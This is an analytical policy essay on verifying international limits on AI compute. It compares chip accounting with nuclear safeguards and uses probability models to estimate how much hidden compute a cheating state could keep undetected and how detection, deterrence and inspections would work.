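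Khan's network was also unusually easy to monitor because it offered a state nearly everything it needed from one source. An agency inside the network could therefore see much of what Libya was getting. By contrast, reporters in mid-2024 counted about 70 sellers of restricted AI chips in China, and an agency that penetrated one of them would see only that seller's trade.

### Iraq before 1991 and in 2002

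Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly inspected the nuclear sites that Iraq had declared, while Iraq worked to enrich uranium elsewhere. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections. The inspection system of the time concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Inspectors could have accounted for all the material Iraq had declared and still missed the program.

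In 1993 the IAEA began developing ways to check that a state's declarations were complete as well as correct. This led to the 1997 Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Once the IAEA concludes that a state has no hidden nuclear activity, it may relax some routine checks at declared plants. Kuperman and colleagues object that this relies on the IAEA being able to find every secret facility. A compute agreement could face the same choice between counting known chips carefully and searching for unknown ones.

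In 2002 American agencies wrongly believed that Iraq had a nuclear program. Iraq had been buying aluminum tubes, which analysts thought were for centrifuges. The WMD Commission later found that the tubes were for conventional rockets, according to WordDisk's *Iraq Intelligence Commission*. The Arms Control Association quotes the commission's verdict that the agencies were "dead wrong in almost all of [their] pre-war judgments" about Iraq's suspected weapons.

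The mistake was about the tubes' purpose, so a better count would not have helped. A cap on total stock avoids this problem for finished AI chips, because they count against the limit regardless of use. The problem returns further up the supply chain, where a lithography machine can print either phone processors or AI chips. A verifier who assumed that every machine was making AI chips could accuse a state that was complying.

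### Are chips easier to count than plutonium?

In one respect they are much easier. A chip is a separate object that can carry a serial number, whereas the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is mostly in solution. Where nuclear material also comes as separate items, the IAEA expects the amount unaccounted for to be zero, and it investigates any difference as a sign of a problem. Inspectors don't even have to check every item. The IAEA's formula for the number to check is

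n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of items on the list, D is the number of missing items that the inspector wants to detect, and β is the accepted chance of missing them all. For a list of 1 million chips and a 90% chance of detection, it gives:

| Chips missing from the list | Chips to check at random |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 231 |
| 1,000 | 2,300 |
| 100 | 22,763 |

At Rokkasho, accounting alone would have a 6% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity of plutonium, which is about 0.1% of the plant's annual total. If 0.1% of a million chips were missing, inspectors could detect the loss with 90% probability by checking 2,300 of them.

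But this works only if the state provides a list, lets inspectors choose from it and cannot fool them with fakes. The IAEA lists dummy items and material borrowed from another site during an inspection among the ways a state could cheat. Servers are easy to move, so inspectors would need serial numbers that a state could not copy, or would have to visit several sites at once. Even a perfect check of the list would miss smuggled chips that were never on it.

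Even honest lists of countable things can be badly wrong. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *An error in Japan's civilian plutonium declarations* (2014) describes how Japan left 640 kg of plutonium, or 80 significant quantities, out of two annual declarations. The plutonium was in fresh fuel that an operator had loaded into a reactor in March 2011. The reactor did not run in the period the declarations covered, so the fuel was still unused, but it no longer fell into any category officials were adding up. Epoch AI made a similar mistake when it double-counted Oracle's chips.

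Chips are also harder to track than nuclear material. Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and emit radiation. A chip in storage emits nothing, and 100,000 of them in eight-chip servers would fit in a warehouse. Kuperman and colleagues counted only about 25 nuclear fuel-cycle facilities operating worldwide, most of them enrichment plants, while Epoch AI's incomplete list of large AI data centers has 96. Chips compare better at the point of manufacture, since few fabs make them, but a verifier would have to start recording them there, before they spread through ordinary trade.

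Compute also has no accepted significant quantity. The IAEA's 8 kg figure comes from the physics and engineering of a bomb and is the same in its 2001 and 2022 glossaries. How much compute is dangerous depends on what developers can do with it, and better algorithms keep lowering the amount they need. Researchers have proposed amounts of hidden compute that an agreement might tolerate, but governments have not agreed on one.

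Old mistakes in counting chips matter less as the chips become obsolete. A chip that analysts missed in 2010 hardly matters now, whereas Japan was still explaining plutonium from 1977 a quarter of a century later. But obsolescence also means that analysts have less time to detect chips while the information is still useful. A state could install hidden servers and finish a training run within months, and Epoch AI's ownership figures for China are already 11 months old.

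Outside estimates of China's AI chips fall far short of nuclear accounting standards when judged by the formula for Rokkasho. The best estimate of the stock at the end of 2025 was 1.86 million H100e, with a 95% upper bound of 2.8 million, which corresponds to a standard error of about 25%. With these figures, the formula gives a smallest reliably detectable excess of about 1.5 million H100e, or four fifths of the estimated stock. This result is rough because errors that large are not symmetrical. To detect 100,000 hidden H100e with the same confidence, the verifier would need a standard error of about 1.6%. Nuclear inspectors achieve about 1% at reprocessing plants, using the operator's books and measurements taken inside the building.

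Some nuclear agreements relied on counts made from outside the country. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union verified their early arms limits with satellites, and presumably spies, before they accepted inspections. Those treaties limited missiles and other deployed weapons, many of which are large and stay in known places. For material that a state can hide in a building, intelligence agencies have mostly given the IAEA tips about suspicious sites, which inspectors then visit.

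Baker is fairly optimistic about AI agreements. The strongest widely used version of each kind of nuclear verification has had no known major failure, though undiscovered violations would not appear in that record. He argues that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying rules on AI training would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have managed. But his proposed system depends on inspecting the chips and on mechanisms built into them. He recommends starting with a limited version, because the strongest nuclear systems grew out of weaker ones. For example, the Americans and Soviets inspected each other's intermediate-range missiles before their long-range ones.

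## Models of deliberate cheating and how much hidden compute an agreement can tolerate

The traders in the American smuggling cases wanted to make money, and they were evading export controls that China has no duty to enforce. A state that meant to break a compute cap could start acquiring chips before the agreement took effect, and it would control the officials who keep its records. It would also have more to lose than a trader if caught. No court case covers this kind of cheating, so estimates of how much a state could hide come from models.

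### The Plan A estimate

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published one of the few public estimates of hidden compute in its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*. In the scenario's Plan A, which the group recommends but doesn't predict, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, delaying superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) from 2030 to 2040. The group estimates that if China ran a competent effort to divert chips for a year before the deal, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation.

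That is an 80% interval, so it leaves roughly a 10% chance that China could get more than 1.4%. A 95% upper bound would be nearer 2% if the uncertainty is roughly lognormal. The scenario has about 200 million H100e worldwide at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. The top figure equals the 95% upper bound on China's total AI chips at the end of 2025.

The estimate holds only if the United States competently carries out Plan A's policies. Under those policies, according to Astral Codex Ten, the two countries would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate all existing ones, and move them to data centers that both sides can audit. Chip factories, buyers and data centers would have to register with their governments and accept inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A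 Dystopian Surveillance State*. This system does not exist yet, and even in the scenario it is not politically feasible until 2028 or 2029.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that the AI 2040 plan needs declarations and new monitoring equipment covering about 99% of the world's AI compute. He notes that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection, trustworthy reporting and large-scale monitoring is behind schedule or has not started. The project's estimate of the plan's chance of happening is low, at 3% to 15% according to Friedman and 5% to 20% according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

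Recent smuggling suggests that the Plan A interval depends heavily on those policies. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e was about 3.3% of the world total at the end of 2025, more than twice the top of the interval. Even the low end of its range was 1.4%. The comparison is loose, because smugglers moved those chips over more than one year and the United States had plenty of evidence of the smuggling. But the Plan A interval clearly does not describe what China could hide from American intelligence today.

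A cheating state would get diminishing returns from a longer head start. If the world's stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, about 60% of the chips that exist when a deal begins are less than a year old, and another 24% are between one and two years old. Preparing for two years instead of one would enlarge the pool of chips the state could draw on by only 40%, though a slower effort might also attract less attention.

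In a discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a reply on the project's behalf estimates a roughly 10% chance that, after the deal began, a covert project would reach AI better than top human experts before 2040 without being detected. The other 90% includes covert projects that stay hidden but make too little progress, so it is not the chance of catching one. The reply also estimates a roughly 50% chance that the deal would dissolve or seriously degrade in that time.

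The AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. In its scenario, governments are confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, partly because they have reliable lie detectors and ways to verify AI work without exposing its contents. The group thinks a covert project would very likely be discovered even without those inventions, but it is less sure.

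### Finding a shipment and noticing a program

The United States could have unambiguous evidence of a violation and still not know where most of the chips were. Suppose a state brings in ten equal consignments, each with a 25% chance of discovery, the same as Epoch AI's median detection rate for smuggled chips. If the discoveries are independent, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.75^10 ≈ 94%

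The state would still keep about three quarters of its chips unless the first discovery led investigators to the rest.

Independence is a generous assumption when one government organizes everything. Suppose instead that the whole operation is either well run, so that each consignment has a 5% chance of discovery, or badly run, so that each has a 45% chance. If the two are equally likely, the average is still 25%, but the chance of finding at least one consignment falls:

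½ × (1 − 0.95^10) + ½ × (1 − 0.55^10) ≈ 70%

| How discoveries are related | Average number found | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2.5 | 94% |
| The operation is either well run or badly run | 2.5 | 70% |
| Investigators find all ten or none | 2.5 | 25% |

The detection rate is 25% in every row, so a verifier could not work out from that rate how likely it was to notice the program. The middle row also averages two cases, a badly run operation that investigators would almost certainly notice and a well-run one that they would have only a 40% chance of noticing.

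A government can also notice a program without finding any of the shipments. Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* (2026) describes a report, citing a US official, that Washington believed the Chinese developer DeepSeek had a data center in Inner Mongolia full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips but was unsure how DeepSeek had obtained them. Under a treaty that banned such chips, this would be a serious finding if true, but it would be little help in estimating how many other chips had come by the same route.

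### What a warning proves

Private traders might go on smuggling after a government had signed an agreement and was trying to comply. A seized consignment would then prove that somebody was smuggling, but it would not prove that the state was behind it. How far a warning should change a verifier's mind depends on how often it would get one anyway, and on how likely it thought a secret program was beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a program after a warning is

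p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the chance that the verifier gave it beforehand, d is the chance of a warning if there is a program, and f is the chance of a warning if there is none. With d at 94%, the results are:

| Chance of a program before the warning | After the warning, if f is 20% | After the warning, if f is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | 28% |
| 10% | 34% | 68% |
| 50% | 83% | 95% |

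Two officials could therefore accept the same evidence and still disagree about what to do. With a 20% false-alarm rate, an official who initially put the chance of a secret program at 2% would still think one unlikely after an alarm, while an official who started at 50% might be ready to accuse the other side.

The absence of warnings is also evidence, but only if the verifier would probably have noticed a program. Suppose an official initially puts the chance of a program at 10%, and f is 5%. If d is 94%, receiving no warning lowers that chance to less than 1%. If d is really 70%, the chance falls only to about 3%, and if d is 25%, to about 8%. A verifier that wrongly treated the consignments as independent would therefore be too reassured by the absence of warnings.

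The standard of proof also matters for the Plan A estimate, which covers what China could obtain without leaving *unambiguous* evidence. Washington might strongly suspect cheating well before the evidence became unambiguous. If it were willing to act on suspicion, for example by demanding an inspection, China could safely hide less than the estimate implies.

### How much is too much depends on the rule

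Baker and colleagues give the example of an agreement under which states deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating the models' risks to international security. A few hidden chips would do little to undermine that agreement, because a state can hardly deploy a model widely in secret.

Hidden chips matter much more under a ban on large training runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose such a ban in MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored facility.

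At 40% of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s carry out about 3 × 10^26 16-bit operations in 90 days, or half as many as they could at 8-bit precision. A treaty would therefore have to specify which kind of operation it counts. One thousand H100s would reach MIRI's 10^24 limit in about a month. Sixteen, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take five years to reach it, but they could pass the 10^22 threshold for monitoring in 18 days. An owner could therefore break the monitoring rule without having too many chips in one place.

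Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten compare MIRI's proposal with three more from 2025: Al Ramiah and colleagues' proposal for a global compute regime, Miotti and colleagues' *A Narrow Path*, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The chip counts below assume 16-bit operations and chips running at 40% of peak speed during training.

| Proposal | Largest training run allowed (operations) | H100s that could reach it in 90 days | Limit on cluster size |
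|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 325 | 16 H100e outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | 3,250 | None listed |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 325,000 | 10^19 operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 325,000 | 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s |

The largest permitted training run differs between proposals by a factor of a thousand. Where a proposal also limits cluster size, that limit can be the stricter one. Under Miotti and colleagues' rules, the largest permitted cluster would need about eight years to reach the limit on training runs, so a state that wanted to reach it sooner would first have to build an illegal cluster.

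At the end of 2025, 0.1% of the world's AI compute was about 20,000 H100e and 1.4% was about 280,000. If a state could link all its hidden chips together, it would reach the limits in these times:

| Hidden H100s | 10^24 operations | 10^25 operations | 10^27 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10 months | 80 years |
| 20,000 | 35 hours | 15 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
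| 280,000 | 2.5 hours | 25 hours | 3.5 months |

A hidden stock at the bottom of the Plan A interval could exceed MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half, but would need four years to reach 10^27. To be sure that nobody could reach MIRI's limit in 90 days, a verifier would have to rule out a hidden cluster of 325 H100s, or about 0.0016% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Satellites cannot reliably find sites anywhere near that small, so Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain tracking, mandatory reporting, intelligence, whistleblowers and inspections. They believe their agreement would be technically sufficient today, but expect advances in AI to weaken it.

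A breach of the limit would not always be dangerous. Developers have already trained many models with more than 10^24 operations, so one secret run slightly above the limit would produce nothing new. Even without an agreed significant quantity for compute, an agreement with a low limit could survive some undetected breaches if the hidden compute stayed well below what a dangerous project would need.

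### The gap between a hidden project and its rivals

The main argument for tolerating a small hidden share of compute is that whoever had it would be far behind. The AI Futures Project expects a covert project to have about 30 times less compute than the leading AI companies had before the deal. In the version of the scenario where China cheats, it hides about 500,000 H100e, while lawful projects have about 100 million for AI research alone. Astral Codex Ten assumes that China hides 1.5% of the chips and cites the AI Futures Project's calculation that China would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage with them.

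Better algorithms could close that gap without any more chips. If they cut the compute needed for a given level of capability threefold each year, an estimate Scher and Thiergart cite, a project with 30 times less compute could match the leading companies' starting position in about three years. At 1.4-fold a year, it would take ten years. The hidden project would then have caught up with the companies whose progress had prompted the agreement, though it would not necessarily have a dangerous model.

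How quickly a hidden project could improve its algorithms depends partly on how much compute the research needs. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites a study which found that developers had needed less than 8 H100 equivalents to come up with about half of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small, so it would be unrealistic to expect a verifier to stop all such research by looking for chips.

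But ideas that work in small experiments often fail in large ones. Scher also cites research showing that the benefits of several of the most important innovations vary with scale. A team with eight chips could find a promising method but need thousands of chips to test whether it helps a leading model. The study of small experiments is therefore strong evidence that some research would continue in secret, but weaker evidence that a small project could keep improving its models at the old rate.

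A ban on the research might slow it further. Scher informally estimates that worldwide effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls the figure speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, a fall to 10% would reduce a threefold yearly improvement to about 1.12-fold, and the 30-fold gap would last 31 years. That is probably too optimistic, because researchers in a state's secret program would have little reason to fear prosecution, the first tenth of the effort may produce much more than a tenth of the progress, and AI systems could do more of the work.

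Plan A creates another difficulty by requiring companies to publish the research behind their models. Publication would make lawful projects easier to check and spread the technology more widely, but a hidden project could copy every published method. The AI Futures Project replies that its plan therefore has governments restrain work on algorithms and lets lawful projects advance mainly by adding compute, since the added chips would not spread to a hidden project.

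That reply depends on the lawful stock continuing to grow. Under a cap on total compute, lawful projects could not pull further ahead by adding chips. Under a ban on large training runs, the number of chips they own would matter even less. If nobody else may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, a state with 100,000 hidden H100s can pass that limit in seven hours. Having 200 times as many chips helps its rivals only if they are allowed to use them, or could start doing so quickly after discovering a violation.

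The lawful chips would then serve as a reserve, because a cheating state would risk starting a race against an opponent with far more compute. However, Tom Davidson warns that a large reserve is "dry tinder", because companies could quickly redirect all that compute to developing more powerful AI if the agreement broke down. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes the project's answer, mutually assured compute destruction, in which the United States and China could each destroy the other's data centers.

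On this evidence, a hidden share of about 1% looks tolerable for some years under an agreement like Plan A, if lawful compute grows and governments slow work on algorithms. It looks much harder to tolerate under an agreement that freezes lawful compute for decades.

### Whether a verifier could deter cheating or respond in time

Even a verifier that expected to find only a few of the chips might deter a state from hiding any. If a successful hidden program would be worth G to the state, discovery would cost it L, and the chance of discovery is q, cheating has a positive expected payoff when

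(1 − q) × G > q × L

If q is 94%, a penalty worth only about 6% of the prize would deter a state that thinks this way. At 70%, the penalty would have to be worth 43% of the prize, and at 25%, three times the prize. Deterrence is therefore much weaker if all the shipments are likely to succeed or fail together.

The state probably also knows more than the verifier about how good its operation is. In the earlier example, the overall chance of discovery was 70%, but a state with a well-run operation would face only a 40% chance. Deterring it would take a penalty about 1.5 times the prize. If leaders thought the prize was a permanent military advantage, it is hard to see what penalty would be large enough.

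Deterrence also requires the verifier to respond to what it finds. The blog post *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes Plan A for having no procedure for the United States and China to settle disputes before resorting to destruction. A co-author of the plan replies that even if countries had to improvise a response to each dispute, the agreement would still be significantly better than none.

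The critic was not persuaded, and pointed out that nuclear deterrence works partly because both sides know that radar can detect a missile launch. Evidence of a dangerous AI project might be no clearer than the opinion of a panel of experts who often disagree. Friedman adds that deliberately leaving data centers open to attack could tempt a government to strike first or act on a false alarm. These are good objections to relying on destruction as the penalty, but they apply less to milder responses, such as sanctions or a demand for an inspection, which a government can reverse if it is wrong.

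How much time a verifier has to respond depends on the kind of violation. If a hidden project needed a decade to become dangerous, investigators could spend years following up uncertain leads. If the violation were a single training run, 100,000 H100s could exceed the 10^25 limit in three days, and the verifier would probably learn of it only afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten don't analyze the response to a detected violation, so their results on which sites can be detected don't show that detecting one would be enough to stop it.

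### What declarations, registries and inspections add

Without a declaration, a government that discovers 5,000 AI chips belonging to a rival has to work out whether they push the rival's total over the cap. If the rival has submitted what it says is a complete list of its sites, and the chips are at a site not on the list, the discovery is evidence of a breach whatever the total. This should reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, a warning would raise an official's estimate from 10% to 34% if the false-alarm rate were 20%, but to 68% if it were 5%.

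A registry that tracks new chips from the factory would stop the hidden stock from growing. As Koopmanschap and Barten explain, if every new chip goes to a monitored site, the verifier only has to search for chips that existed when the agreement began. Those hidden chips would also wear out, though perhaps slowly. If a tenth of the remaining chips failed each year, 59% would still work after five years. Growth in lawful compute would shrink the hidden share faster, from 1% to 0.16% in two years if the recent pace continued.

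Some of the necessary checks on buyers already exist. According to Astral Codex Ten, the rules the United States adopted in January 2026 to allow certain chip sales to China require chipmakers to identify their customers and have an outside laboratory test the chips. But those rules support American export controls and do not give either government the right to inspect the other's chips.

Inspectors could start counting chips at declared data centers without waiting for new technology, according to Scher and Thiergart. Together with cameras and location checks, the counts would make it harder for a state to move declared chips to a secret project, but they would not reveal chips the state had never declared.

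Inspectors looking for hidden data centers would need the right to visit undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this power. A similar power over data centers might still discourage cheating, but the chemical weapons example suggests that governments could be reluctant to use it based on an uncertain warning.

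People who know about a secret project are another source of evidence. Scher suggests interviewing researchers and offering rewards and asylum to whistleblowers. He cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission's program, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Suppose 500 people work on a hidden project and each has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in any year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them reports it is 63% in the first year and 95% within three years. The chance would be much lower if they were all loyal or all afraid of the same security service.

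Adding a different kind of evidence can help more than collecting more of the same kind. If intelligence on shipments has a 70% chance of revealing a program, and interviews and inspections together have an independent 50% chance, the combined chance is 85%. A second source that missed every program the first one missed would add nothing. Inspectors and whistleblowers are particularly useful because they can reveal a project even if nobody noticed the chips arriving.

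Friedman warns that each side would still have to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the other's first declaration, and would worry that inspections were a cover for spying. Governments would therefore want to keep their own intelligence sources. Scher notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed for this by authorizing national technical means and forbidding each party to interfere with the other's. A compute agreement could include the same rule, but it would be of limited use to a government that had not yet built its own monitoring capability. IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI compute.
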